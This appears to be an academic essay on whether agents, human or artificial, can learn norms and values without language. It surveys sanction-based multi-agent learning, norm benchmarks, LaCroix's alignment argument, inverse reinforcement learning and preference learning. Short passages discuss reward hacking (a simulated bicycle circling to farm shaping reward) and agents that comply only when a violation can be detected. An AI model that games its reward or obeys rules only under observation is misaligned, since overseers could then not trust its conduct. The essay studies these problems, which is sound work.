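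Some homesigners in Nicaragua have reached adulthood without learning a shared language. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011) studied four who had jobs, friends and money to spend. The four presumably conformed to many norms, since it is hard to keep a job otherwise. The study was about number, but its results are a reason not to infer too much from everyday success. Although the four handled money, they could not reliably match the exact number of objects in sets larger than three. They may have recognised banknotes by their appearance. Similarly, a homesigner who waits his turn in a shop might understand queuing, or might only have learned that people get angry if he walks to the front.

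Late access to language also affects how well people understand one another's mistakes. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) tested deaf adults who had learned Nicaraguan Sign Language when it was new and had few signs for mental states. Most had difficulty predicting what someone with a false belief would do, even in a test that used pictures. Two years later, they had learned more of these signs and did better. Difficulty recognizing false beliefs matters for norms that depend on what a person believed. Someone who cannot tell that a colleague took an umbrella because she thought it was hers may treat her as a thief, but he could still understand that people should not take one another's umbrellas.

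A few people have described their lives before they learned a language. In 1892 the philosopher William James published the recollections of Theophilus d'Estrella, a deaf artist who had communicated only by gesture until he went to school. James concluded that d'Estrella had subtle moral thoughts before he could express them to others. Wittgenstein later questioned similar recollections by another deaf man, Melville Ballard, asking how Ballard could be sure that he had correctly translated his wordless thoughts into words. This doubt is especially serious for norms, because a man who remembers being afraid after a theft may describe the fear as guilt once he has learned the word.

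Nobody appears to have tested directly whether adult homesigners follow norms, though it would not be especially difficult. An experimenter could silently show a homesigner how to sort some unfamiliar objects, and a second person could then sort them differently. The homesigner could object by gesture or by moving the objects back. If he did not, the cause could be his lack of language or the isolation that often goes with it, since people who cannot talk to their neighbours also miss many of the disputes from which others learn norms.

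### Losing language after learning norms

Adults with severe aphasia have lost much of their ability to produce and understand language, usually after a stroke. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson use evidence from these adults to argue that complex thought does not require language. Some people with severe aphasia can still do arithmetic, solve logical problems and work out what other people believe. Brain scans of healthy adults also support this conclusion, because the regions that respond strongly to sentences respond little when people do sums or solve puzzles.

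In 2000, Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a man known as S.A., who could barely understand or produce a sentence but passed tests of whether he understood that someone else had a false belief. His case seriously challenges the view that a person needs sentences to think about other people's thoughts. It also shows that losing language later in life need not cause the trouble Pyers and Senghas found in late learners.

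The two kinds of case provide evidence on different questions. S.A. had spoken normally for decades, so language could have helped him develop abilities that no longer depended on it. His case, like that of Churchland's aunt, therefore shows which abilities people can keep without language, but not whether they could have learned them without it.

Critics also doubt that language contributes so little to thought. The philosopher Guy Dove told the *New York Times* that Fedorenko and colleagues went too far, because people may, for example, think about democracy partly by rehearsing conversations about it. Dove accepts that thought is possible without language but thinks language can improve it. An experiment by Gary Lupyan and Daniel Mirman (2013) suggests that language may help people group things by a single feature. People with aphasia had particular trouble picking out pictures that belonged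 to a category when its members shared only one feature, such as being green, and less trouble when they shared many, as farm animals do.

If this result extends to conduct, it could matter more for some norms than for others. A violent attack differs from a friendly greeting in many ways, but taking one's own coat may differ from stealing an identical one only in who owns it. Words might help people keep track of that one difference. But aphasia often comes with damage to brain areas near those used for language, so trouble with single features might not result from the loss of words.

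The main evidence on aphasia concerns arithmetic, logic and understanding other minds, and here too nobody appears to have tested norms directly. Researchers could show people with severe aphasia short silent films and ask them to place a picture of each under a smiling or a frowning face. Pairs of films that differed only in who owned a coat would test whether people still tracked ownership. A more revealing test would be to demonstrate a new, arbitrary rule, such as always putting the blue cup on the left, and see whether they objected when somebody broke it. They could not have learned that rule in words before the stroke, although a lifetime of talking about other rules could still help them.

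## Whether artificial agents can learn norms from sanctions

Adults who have never had a language are rare, and even they grow up among people who talk. But engineers can build an agent that has never encountered a word and put it in a community whose rules it could not have known in advance. If the agent starts to avoid what the community forbids, it must have learned to do so from the others' behavior.

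Suppose the café robot moves to a café where everyone walks clockwise around the tables, for no particular reason. Customers scowl at the robot and at one another for going the wrong way. If the robot's designers deduct points whenever someone scowls at it, ordinary reinforcement learning will gradually make it go clockwise. But the robot loses no points when customers scowl at one another, so its training gives it little reason to learn from those scowls. People learn a good deal by watching others get into trouble. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that sanctions affect their target and also show onlookers what is normative, and that standard reinforcement learning has difficulty accounting for this.

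### Taboo berries

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield divides a community's norms into a classification, which labels acts as punishable or not, and an enforcement scheme, through which members punish the punishable ones. In an early experiment, reported in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues supplied the classification and left a group of agents to learn enforcement and compliance.

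The agents moved around a grid, received only an image of their surroundings, and earned 4 points for each berry they ate. The berries came in 24 colours, one of which was poisonous. The poison took effect 100 steps after an agent ate the berry, and from then on each berry earned 1 point instead of 4. The agent might have eaten many other berries by then, so it could not easily learn which colour had caused the loss.

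Agents could also fire a punishing beam, which took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. In one condition, the poisonous berry was taboo, and eating one visibly marked an agent by changing its colour. An agent that hit a marked offender received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. The offender lost almost the value of nine berries, possibly long before the poison took effect. Agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry better when it was taboo.

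Köster and colleagues then added a "silly rule", a taboo on a harmless berry. With this rule, the agents learned to punish and comply faster and more reliably, and the group did better in the middle stages of training. The published version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), reports higher overall returns. The agents probably improved because the extra taboo gave them more practice at recognising and punishing offenders, a skill they could also use to enforce the useful taboo.

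The agents didn't need the idea of a rule for this. Köster and colleagues deliberately did not assume that agents understood rules or preferred to keep them. The two taboos were alike to an agent that hadn't worked out what the poison did, because eating berries of either colour led to a loss. The offences were also built into the game, as was a reward for punishing them. Without that reward, the agents would have had no reason to punish, much as chimpanzees did nothing about thefts from others.

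### Learning what the group disapproves of

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, left the classification to the agents as well. An agent has a sanctioning opportunity whenever another agent is within range of its beam. Firing counts as disapproval and not firing counts as approval. Every agent receives a record of all these opportunities, including what the potential punisher saw and whether it fired. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this record to a database of drivers honking at one another, accessible to every car.

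Each agent uses the record to train its own classifier. This is a neural network that takes in an image and gives out a number Ψ between 0 and 1, an estimate of how likely the group is to disapprove. Its error on a single example is

−ln Ψ, if the punisher fired

−ln(1 − Ψ), if the punisher held fire

If Ψ is 0.9, the error is about 0.11 when the punisher fired and 2.30 when it did not. Training changes the weights to reduce the average error, so the classifier gets better at predicting what makes the punisher fire.

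A prediction does not give an agent any reason to act on it. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore added a term to each agent's reward that makes it worthwhile to punish as the group does:

+α, if the agent fires and Ψ is at least 0.5

−β, if the agent fires and Ψ is below 0.5

0, if the agent holds fire

In the main experiments, the penalty for punishing against the group's pattern (β) was twice the reward for punishing in line with it (α). Agents also have a reason to avoid whatever gets them hit, because a hit freezes the target for 25 steps, and a target hit again soon afterwards loses 10 points. As agents come to agree on whom to punish, these sanctions become more consistent.

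Vinitsky and colleagues tried the design in two games in which agents had to share out work and agree on what to do. In one, agents could replant berry bushes in red, green or blue, and each colour grew faster the more of it there was. Everyone would gain if the field were all one colour, but half the agents got twice as much reward from red berries and the other half from green. Each agent also did better in the short run by eating while others planted. In the other game, apples grew only if agents concentrated on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution.

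Groups with the classifier earned more in both games than groups of ordinary reinforcement learners. In the berry game, the leading colour came to fill more than half the field on average. The agents achieved this by changing whom they fired at, since they fired about as often as the ordinary learners in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game. Small accidents early in training also grew into lasting patterns, and some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred to the other colours. That makes the agents more like human communities, which also enforce norms that suit nobody.

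Agents that learned only from the sanctions they witnessed themselves did better than ordinary learners, though not as well as agents with the full public record of sanctions. The classifier also had to stop learning after a certain point. When it kept learning, returns rose early and then fell, perhaps because the agents had stopped committing the offence and the classifier no longer had the examples it needed to recognise the offence.

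The games made the classification easier than it would be in everyday life. An agent took on the colour of the berry it had last planted and could turn grey after eating, so a single image usually showed who was working and who was living off the others. A classifier could therefore succeed by learning that grey agents get punished. If someone swapped the colours after training, it would identify the workers as the ones to punish. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their design can pick up only norms that have a visible cue.

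A more important limitation for whether these agents follow a norm is that the extra reward depends only on whom an agent punishes. The agent learns a standard for others, but it isn't rewarded for applying that standard to its own conduct, and it complies because it has learned which actions risk punishment with the beam.

### Inferring rules from conduct alone

A newcomer can also learn norms by watching people follow them. If regulars keep walking past an empty table by the window, a visitor may suspect that it is reserved without seeing anyone scolded for sitting there. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that reason this way. Each agent assumes that the others share some set of norms and otherwise pursue their own interests, so when another agent passes up something it would normally want, the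 observer treats this as evidence of a norm.

Suppose a learner assigns a 5% probability to a rule against taking apples from another agent's territory. It then sees a hungry agent walk past such an apple without taking it. If the learner expects this behavior 90% of the time when the rule exists and 30% of the time when it does not, then by Bayes' theorem the observation triples the odds of the rule, raising its probability from 5% to about 14%. After six such observations, the probability is about 97%.

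In the main experiment, a learner watched three experienced agents that followed five norms, such as one requiring cleaners to clean the river when it was more than 30% polluted. The learner became confident of most of them within 300 steps, whereas earlier agents that learned by trial and error had needed millions. By the end it had found 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it believed in were real. For example, some learners concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was more than 55% polluted. The cleaners never let it get that dirty, so the learners had never seen anyone move in those conditions.

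Sanctions would help an agent distinguish what a community forbids from what merely never happens. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that a sanction is both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to comply with it. Their own agents didn't need that motive, because the researchers had built in an intrinsic penalty for violating any norm an agent believed to exist.

The learner was fast partly because Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave it a list of 68 possible norms, written in a formal language with terms for apples, territories and roles. The learner used no English, but it did not have to discover that territory might matter. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents started with images and no list of rules, and needed far more experience.

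### Fifty hidden norms

Researchers have begun to test whether an agent can enter an unfamiliar community and work out its norms, an ability Hadfield calls normative competence. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the definition as an agent's ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to the behaviour that produced them, and adjust both its compliance and its own sanctioning accordingly. The definition does not mention language or any sense that an act is wrong, so a purely self-interested agent could meet it.

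*NormGym*, which appeared in November 2026, puts a newcomer in a small simulated public place, such as a café, bank or library, with between five and nine other agents. The newcomer has to reach one place and then leave by a door. A hidden norm governs everyone, and there are 50 of these in four families:

- 12 norms of access, such as never leaving by the bottom door
- 11 norms of procedure, such as moving only on even-numbered turns
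- 16 norms of coordination, which prescribe the shape of a queue
- 11 norms of allocation, such as filling the seats from left to right

Li and colleagues made the norms arbitrary so that agents could not rely on what they already knew.

The forbidden moves remain possible, so the newcomer cannot discover the norm by bumping into walls. For each move, let w be 1 if the norm permits it and 0 if not. The sanction is

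ω = 1 − w

so it is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Everyone sees a red cross on the offender for one step. The newcomer's reward is

reward = task reward − λω

where λ is the size of the penalty. Each of the two goals earns 10 points, each step costs 0.1, and λ is 20, so one violation cancels out the whole task.

In the first phase of the test, a language model spends 200 steps in the café, revising a written guess about the norm as it goes. In the second, it must act on its final guess in new episodes, some in the same café and some in a place with a different layout. The shortest route always breaks the norm, so an agent cannot pass by accident while pursuing its goals. It achieves joint success only if it reaches both goals without a violation.

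For comparison, Li and colleagues trained reinforcement learners that had no language. Each was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates how much future reward each possible action will bring. They trained a separate network on each norm for a million steps, using both a plain version and one with added convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in the map.

| Newcomer | Joint success, seen layout | Joint success, unseen layouts | Task success, seen layout |
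|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, plain | 8.0% | 2.0% | 10.7% |
| DQN, convolutional | 12.7% | 2.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |

The best human performances on 25 of the norms averaged 88.0%, which shows that people can solve the tasks but not how well a typical person would do.

The results in the table may not mean that learners without language can hardly learn norms, because the reinforcement learners mostly failed to reach their goals whether or not they had worked out the norm. When Li and colleagues removed the penalties for violations and collisions, the same kinds of network achieved 100.0% and 98.3% task success in the café. With the penalties, they waited on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of episodes they did nothing else.

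The rewards help explain this. Standing still for 100 steps loses 10 points. Reaching both goals in 20 steps earns 18, but two violations on the way reduce this to −22. A network that has not found a permitted route therefore scores higher by standing still, but it will not find one that way. So the low scores show that the penalties stopped the networks from doing the task, but they do not measure how much the networks could have learned about the norms.

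Li and colleagues also tried rewarding the networks for each step towards the goal. Task success rose to 39.0% for the plain version and 54.7% for the convolutional one, but joint success stayed low, at 8.7% and 7.3%. This looks more like a failure to learn norms. But the extra reward favours the shortest route, which is always forbidden in the tests.

The networks succeeded mostly on norms of access, which only required them to avoid or prefer certain places. They never succeeded on norms of procedure or coordination. Some of these were especially hard for a network without memory. For example, one norm requires everyone to visit a marked zone before sitting down, but the network's input did not include whether it had already been there. The results on new layouts are also hard to interpret because each network had trained in only one café. Even without penalties, task success on unseen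 layouts was only 23.7% and 34.3%.

A DQN is also only one algorithm, and not an obvious choice for this problem. The networks could see the crosses on other agents, but they learned only from their own rewards and penalties. They had no classifier like the one Vinitsky and colleagues used to learn from other agents' sanctions, and they could not form hypotheses as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents could. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) tested reinforcement learners in a game between pedestrians and vehicles. They did about as well as language models once engineers had written principles such as predictability into the reward. This suggests that such learners can act on a norm, but not that they can discover one.

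The language models show that an agent can learn some arbitrary norms from a few minutes of simulated social life. GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its score in the café when told the norm, so it failed mostly because it hadn't worked out the norm. But the models made poor use of evidence from other agents. Their beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all when they watched others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that it had to stay away from agents of another group. It saw 173 moves that would have broken this rule go unpenalised, but revised this belief only after it was penalised itself. Human participants more often reported learning by watching others, or equally from watching others and from their own experience.

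The gap between the language models and the DQNs does not show that language made the difference, because the language models are also vastly larger, keep a record of recent events and have learned about social life from an enormous amount of text. A fairer comparison would train a single large network with memory, but no text, in many communities with different norms, and then put it in a community with a new norm. Unlike the DQNs, it would have had the chance to learn how norms work in general. Li and colleagues did something like this with a small language model. After the model was trained on 33 norms, its joint success on the other 17 rose from zero to at most 13.7%, and it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

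### Copying too much

Agents can also appear to have learned a norm when they are copying everything they see. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested this in October with language models that discussed exam questions. Established members shared their reasoning with a newcomer if its messages followed a hidden norm, and otherwise answered "No response." The 48 norms were mostly odd but harmless, such as including a star symbol or replacing "therefore" with a made-up word.

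Models that only had a memory of earlier discussions mostly failed. They did better when Wynn and colleagues added a component that edited the newcomer's messages to fit the community's norms. But when individual members had habits that nobody enforced, the newcomer copied those too. In one community that required a particular symbol, other members happened to use a triangle, the word "side" or the invented word "velmish", and the model inferred that all four were compulsory. The models that followed the norm best generally copied the most unenforced habits.

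Copying everything the others do is a sensible precaution when it has no downside, since a newcomer that does so is unlikely to offend them. To give copying a downside, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave group members wasteful habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Most of the models did not become more selective, and both their accuracy and their norm-following fell sharply. Children also copy pointless actions, often because they think people are supposed to do them, but they copy fewer when copying has a downside.

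In *NormGym*, GPT-5.6 Sol was better at ignoring an irrelevant habit. Li and colleagues took eight norms that the model had learned perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody punished. GPT-5.6 Sol kept a perfect score on six of the eight norms. The sanctions may explain the difference, because the red cross in *NormGym* appears at the moment of the violation, whereas "No response" could be about anything in the message. The models also differed, so the two experiments do not show how much the clearer sanction helped.

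A robot without language could fail in the same way. If the regulars who walk clockwise also tend to wear hats, the robot should notice that nobody scowls at a customer without a hat. To do so, it has to compare people who differ in only one respect and see whether the reaction changes.

### A norm or a price

Even an agent that has worked out exactly what a community punishes may think it is allowed to do those things as long as it accepts the punishment. In 2000 the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported that when day-care centres in Israel began to fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for. They kept coming late after the centres dropped the fine.

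The parents already had a norm, which the fine seems to have weakened, whereas a reinforcement learner starts with something like the fine. The penalty in *NormGym* is only a loss of points, like the café robot's penalty for stepping on the tiles. The agent loses 20 points for a violation and 5 for a collision, so one violation counts the same as four collisions, and training would favour violations if the penalty for them were small enough.

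People also break norms more readily when they gain by it, so an agent's sensitivity to gains and losses cannot show that it has no norm. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* treats this as a matter of degree and suggests measuring how much an agent's compliance depends on outside rewards. Punishment can also convey a message that a loss alone does not. *Punish and Voice* compares punishment with messages about the norm in games where people contribute to a common fund, and finds that punishment increases cooperation when it comes with such a message. Learners without language would have to get the message from something other than words.

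An obvious test is to see what the learner does when nobody can punish it. *NormGym* cannot currently provide this test because it detects every violation. In the games that Vinitsky and colleagues used, an agent is safe from punishment when nobody is in range, so a learner that complies only to avoid sanctions should learn to break the rules then. But continued compliance would not prove that the agent had learned a norm. A network's weights no longer change once training stops, so it may go on avoiding a forbidden zone out of something like habit. A more informative test would be to let it keep learning after the sanctions ended and see how long it complied when violations brought more reward.

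A robot that recognises the clockwise rule in a bank as well as a café has learned more than a route. This is good evidence that it tracks the norm, but it could still be only predicting penalties. Drivers who learn that every bridge in a region charges a toll will expect one at a bridge they have never seen, without thinking that crossing is wrong.

We could also test whether the learner sanctions others. The agents in the berry games did, but their designers rewarded them for it, either with points for hitting offenders or with the bonus for agreeing with the group. In *NormGym* the newcomer can only move or wait, so the test leaves out the part of Hadfield's definition about sanctioning. A better experiment would give the newcomer a way to sanction others that slightly disadvantages it and earns it no reward. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*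 examines whether people who watch others punish some violations extract general rules and apply them to violations they have not seen before. Researchers could test artificial learners for the same ability.

An artificial agent that sanctions others without being rewarded for it may still not be tracking norms. According to *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, much human enforcement may be very simple, because unfamiliar behaviour makes people uncomfortable and uncomfortable people are less friendly. An artificial learner might likewise punish whatever it failed to predict. Experimenters could test for this by including a common offence and a rare but harmless act. A learner that punishes the rare act and ignores the common offence is reacting to surprise.

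Following a norm also involves correcting oneself. Suppose a newcomer has carried a chair to a part of the room where the community does not allow chairs, and nobody has noticed. A learner that knew only the penalty for being caught would leave the chair there, since putting it back would take effort and leaving it would bring no penalty. If the learner put it back, and no earlier training had rewarded it for tidying up, the penalty could not explain why.

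## Whether values must be put into words or written as a reward

In the simulated cafés of *NormGym*, newcomers could learn from sanctions because engineers had already coded each hidden norm and set the penalty for breaking it. A learner might need only a few demonstrations or a set of inborn drives. People would then have less to specify in advance, and perhaps none of it would have to be in words.

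The most direct argument that words are indispensable concerns value alignment, which means getting an AI system's objectives to match what people value. LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that robust alignment requires linguistic communication, a thesis that goes back to a draft, *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022). LaCroix does not claim that language is enough, since people who talk to each other all the time still fail to align their values. The argument has three steps:

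1. Value alignment is a principal-agent problem, the kind that arises when one party (the principal) gets another (the agent) to act on its behalf.
2. Principal-agent problems come from unequal information, not from conflicting values as such.
3. Language is uniquely able to transfer information to any degree of detail.

### Unequal information

The second step relies on a result from economics. Suppose a café owner hires a waiter who would rather rest than work. If she knew everything he knows and saw everything he does, she could write a contract that pays him only for doing what she would have done herself. Their values would still conflict, but this wouldn't harm her. Suppose instead that the owner thinks of a number, and both of them win a prize if the waiter guesses it. They want the same thing, but he will probably still fail. LaCroix concludes that conflicting values are neither sufficient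 nor necessary for a principal-agent problem.

The waiter's contract works only because he already wants money. A new robot has no goals until training gives it some, so its owner could not motivate it with wages, even if she knew every weight in its network and watched everything it did. She would have to change its reward function, and if she wrote the wrong one, the robot would do the wrong thing however closely she watched it. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, accepts that the two cases differ here. Because people program an AI system's objectives and cannot specify them completely, a badly specified objective can cause misalignment by itself.

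This concession weakens the earlier argument, because if some misalignment comes from the objective, a better channel of information would not obviously fix it. LaCroix could answer that the owner wrote the wrong reward because she had no good way to communicate what she wanted. But "unequal information" would then cover almost any failure, and the result about contracts would no longer support the second step.

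The first step has also drawn criticism. In *Travis LaCroix, Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, a review of LaCroix's book, Nyrup (2026) points out that a human agent usually knows more about their own skills and conduct than the principal does. An AI system may have no information about its own behaviour, in which case it couldn't tell its owner anything about that behaviour even if it could talk.

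Language also reduces unequal information less than the argument suggests. Economists distinguish hidden knowledge, as when a job applicant knows how skilled she is and the employer does not, from hidden action, as when an insured driver takes risks that the insurer cannot see. In a third kind of case, both sides know the facts but no court can verify them. The agents in all these cases can speak, but the insurer, for example, would learn more from a recorder in the car than from asking the driver, because it needs evidence that the driver cannot fake. LaCroix's argument fits the guessing game better, because there the principal has information that the agent lacks and would be glad to share it.

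### From very useful to necessary

Even in the guessing game, the owner could hold up her fingers, so she needs words only if the message is complicated. Many messages are, and we can express them by combining words into new sentences, such as "Keep off the tiles unless the kitchen has closed or someone has fallen there," which a frown cannot fully convey. LaCroix is right that this ability to combine words makes language exceptionally flexible. But alignment needs language only if it needs information that nothing else can carry.

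Whether this claim holds depends on what "robust" means. If a robust system has to respect every exception that a speaker could state, the claim is nearly true by definition. If it only has to do what people want in a wide range of unfamiliar situations, the claim is empirical, and guide dogs are some evidence against it. Trainers teach them to refuse a command to step forward when a car is coming, so the dog protects its owner even when she tells it to go. LaCroix allows that simple communication can align simple values, and could add that people have bred dogs to cooperate for thousands of years. Both points are fair, but "simple" must then mean something other than "achievable without language".

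LaCroix also appeals to human history and childhood. Language and cooperation probably evolved together, because people who cooperate across long distances and periods need reports of what others did elsewhere. Parents use language to pass on subtle norms. And asking people what they want is much quicker than working it out by watching them. This is good evidence that language helps. The argument from emergencies comes closest to showing that language is necessary, because there may be no time to collect observations, and training beforehand may not help if people's values have changed since. A stop button would deal with some emergencies, but people could not use it to tell the robot what to do instead.

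LaCroix offers unpersuaded readers a weaker conclusion, that linguistic communication is highly valuable for aligning values. The arguments support this conclusion well, and it is compatible with a learner that acquires values without words, slowly or only within a limited domain.

### Brittle objectives

In a separate argument, LaCroix compares today's reward functions with the rules in early AI programs. Programmers used to write explicit instructions for a system's behaviour, and the systems failed because nobody could foresee every contingency. Neural networks did better because they pick up knowledge that people find hard to state. But engineers still write the objective by hand. The café robot can find its own way around a fallen chair, but it cannot reconsider whether the points it earns reflect what the owner wants. LaCroix infers that objectives must become as flexible as behaviour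 has, and that this will require language.

The diagnosis seems right, but the history suggests a different remedy, which is to let machines learn objectives from examples. Behaviour became flexible when engineers stopped stating rules and let networks learn from examples instead.

Since around 2000, researchers have tried to do this with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. LaCroix objects that many reward functions explain any given behaviour, that the method falsely assumes people behave optimally, and that behaviour is only a proxy for values. For example, a waiter who smokes in every break may wish that he didn't smoke.

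LaCroix likens the first objection to Kripke's puzzle about rules, but that puzzle begins with a word, "plus", so it applies to instructions as much as to demonstrations. The instruction "Keep the customers safe", for example, also fits many rules. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that behaviour leaves much about people's beliefs and preferences unsettled, even for other people, yet people still make agreements and keep up friendships. They add that people, unlike machines, can draw on similar bodies and upbringings when they interpret one another. Ambiguity therefore does not rule out learning from behaviour, but some kinds could be dangerous in a machine.

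### Many rewards for one behaviour

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) treats the ambiguity as the method's key difficulty. In the simplest example, every act has a reward of zero, so no act is better than any other and whatever the person did was optimal.

Other examples are less trivial. Suppose a waiter can carry a cup from the hatch to a table either along the aisle or across the dark tiles. Here are two sets of rewards that he might be pursuing:

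| Step | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Hatch to aisle | 0 | 0 |
| Aisle to table | 10 | 10 |
| Hatch to tiles | −4 | 0 |
| Tiles to table | 10 | 2 |

Let the discount γ be 0.5, so the second step counts half. The aisle is worth 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 under both functions. The tiles are worth −4 + 0.5 × 10 = 1 under the first and 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 under the second. The aisle is better by 4 in either case, so the waiter takes it. The first function penalises stepping on the tiles, while the second only gives a smaller reward for a cup that arrives that way. We could not tell which function he had by watching him choose between these routes, however long we watched.

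The second function comes from the first by potential-based shaping:

r' = r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here r is the old reward for a step, r' is the new one, and the step starts at place s and ends at place s'. The potential Φ can assign any number to each place, except that it must be zero where the task ends. In the example, Φ is 8 for the tiles and 0 everywhere else. The reward for stepping onto the tiles becomes −4 + 0.5 × 8 − 0 = 0, and the reward for going on to the table becomes 10 + 0.5 × 0 − 8 = 2.

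Along any route, each intermediate potential enters the total when the waiter arrives and drops out again when he leaves. After n steps, only this remains:

change in total = γⁿΦ(end) − Φ(start)

Since Φ is zero at the end, shaping changes the total reward of every route from the same starting point by the same amount, so the best route stays the best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) proved this, and also that any change other than shaping and positive rescaling may make a different behaviour best, unless one assumes more about the environment.

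Shaping adds extra rewards to help a machine learn faster, but carelessly chosen ones backfire. In slides on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) describes a simulated bicycle that Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded for riding towards a goal but did not penalise for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen's numerical version subtracts 1 point for every step and adds 3 for each step in the right direction, so the bicycle earns more by circling forever than by collecting 100 points at the goal. Basing the extra reward on a potential removes this incentive, because the bicycle then loses the bonus when it moves away from the goal.

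Shaping is a harmless kind of ambiguity if we only want the robot to choose good routes. Other kinds are not harmless. Suppose that crossing the café at lunchtime leads to a collision half the time, and that waiting earns 0. A careful waiter has a reward of −10 for a collision and 2 for a clear crossing, which averages −4. A malicious one has a reward of 2 for a collision and −10 for a clear crossing, which also averages −4. Both of them wait. Then the café becomes so crowded that nine crossings in ten end in a collision:

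careful: 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 2 = −8.8

malicious: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−10) = 0.8

The careful waiter still waits, and the malicious one sets off. A robot that learned its rewards by watching lunchtimes could have learned either waiter's rewards.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. When actions have different consequences in a new environment, what a machine learned in the old one may place essentially no constraint on how it values those actions, even with unlimited data. Most of the ambiguity is harmless if the environment stays the same. Abbeel and Ng had already shown in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a machine can perform almost as well as an expert without recovering the expert's reward function.

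Skalse and colleagues suggest reducing the ambiguity by combining observations from several environments. Asking our two waiters whether they enjoy knocking people over would be a quicker way to tell them apart, provided that the malicious one answered honestly, but watching them on a crowded afternoon would also work.

All these results assume that the machine has the right model of how people choose. If it mistakes a tired waiter's slips for preferences, seeing more slips will only make it more confident in that mistake. LaCroix's objection that people do not behave optimally therefore remains serious. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats mistaken assumptions about how people choose as a problem alongside ambiguity.

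### Four sources of a standard

Demonstrations are one of several ways to give a machine a standard without describing good conduct to it. These methods differ in how much people have to specify.

| Source of the standard | What people must supply | Whether they need words |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | A formula that scores outcomes | An explicit formula, though not sentences |
| Demonstrations | Examples of good conduct and a model of how the demonstrator chooses | Not for demonstrating |
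| Comparisons | Judgements about which of two clips is better | Not for judging, but usually for briefing the judges |
| Inborn drives | Links between simple cues and rewards | None in evolution, but code in a machine |

Even when a machine learns from demonstrations, people have usually specified a good deal in ways that are easy to overlook. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the expert's reward was a weighted sum of known features, which for driving might be speed, distance from other cars and position in the lane. The machine could work out how much each feature mattered, but people had to list the features first.

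A hand-written reward can lead to conduct that nobody wrote into it. In "Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play" (2025), Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained simulated cars by having them drive among copies of themselves for 1.6 billion kilometres. The cars learned without text or examples of human driving. They gained reward for reaching their destinations and lost it for hitting things, leaving the road, running red lights, straying from their lanes and accelerating harshly. No part of the reward concerned taking turns, but the cars learned to merge one by one where traffic had to squeeze together. They also beat earlier systems on scenarios recorded from real traffic.

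Merging in turn makes sense given the written rewards, since a car that pushes in risks a collision and one that waits forever never arrives. But the engineers had to write in the convention of stopping at red rather than green, because nothing about collisions or destinations favours either colour. A custom with no effect on safety or progress, such as waving to thank another driver, would not have emerged from this reward. Merging in turn also doesn't show that the cars regard pushing in as wrong, since they may only be avoiding crashes.

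### A backflip from comparisons

Some behaviour is easy to recognise but hard to demonstrate or capture in a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used about an hour of human feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person could hardly have demonstrated the movement, because the robot's body was nothing like a human one.

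The robot began by moving more or less at random. A program showed a person two clips of its movements, each one or two seconds long, and the person chose the better one. A second network, the reward predictor, learned to assign rewards that would explain these choices. If the predicted rewards in the clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the predictor's estimate of the chance that the person prefers the first clip is

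P = e^R₁ ÷ (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

With totals of 3 and 1, for example, P is about 0.88. If the person chose the second clip, training would change the predictor's weights to lower the first total relative to the second. Meanwhile, the robot learned to earn the predicted reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. Its new attempts provided new clips, so the person could correct the predictor when the robot found a way to exploit the predictor's weaknesses. Christiano and colleagues needed human judgements on less than 1% of what their agents did. They also taught a car in a video game to drive with the flow of traffic, which is closer to a social norm than a backflip is.

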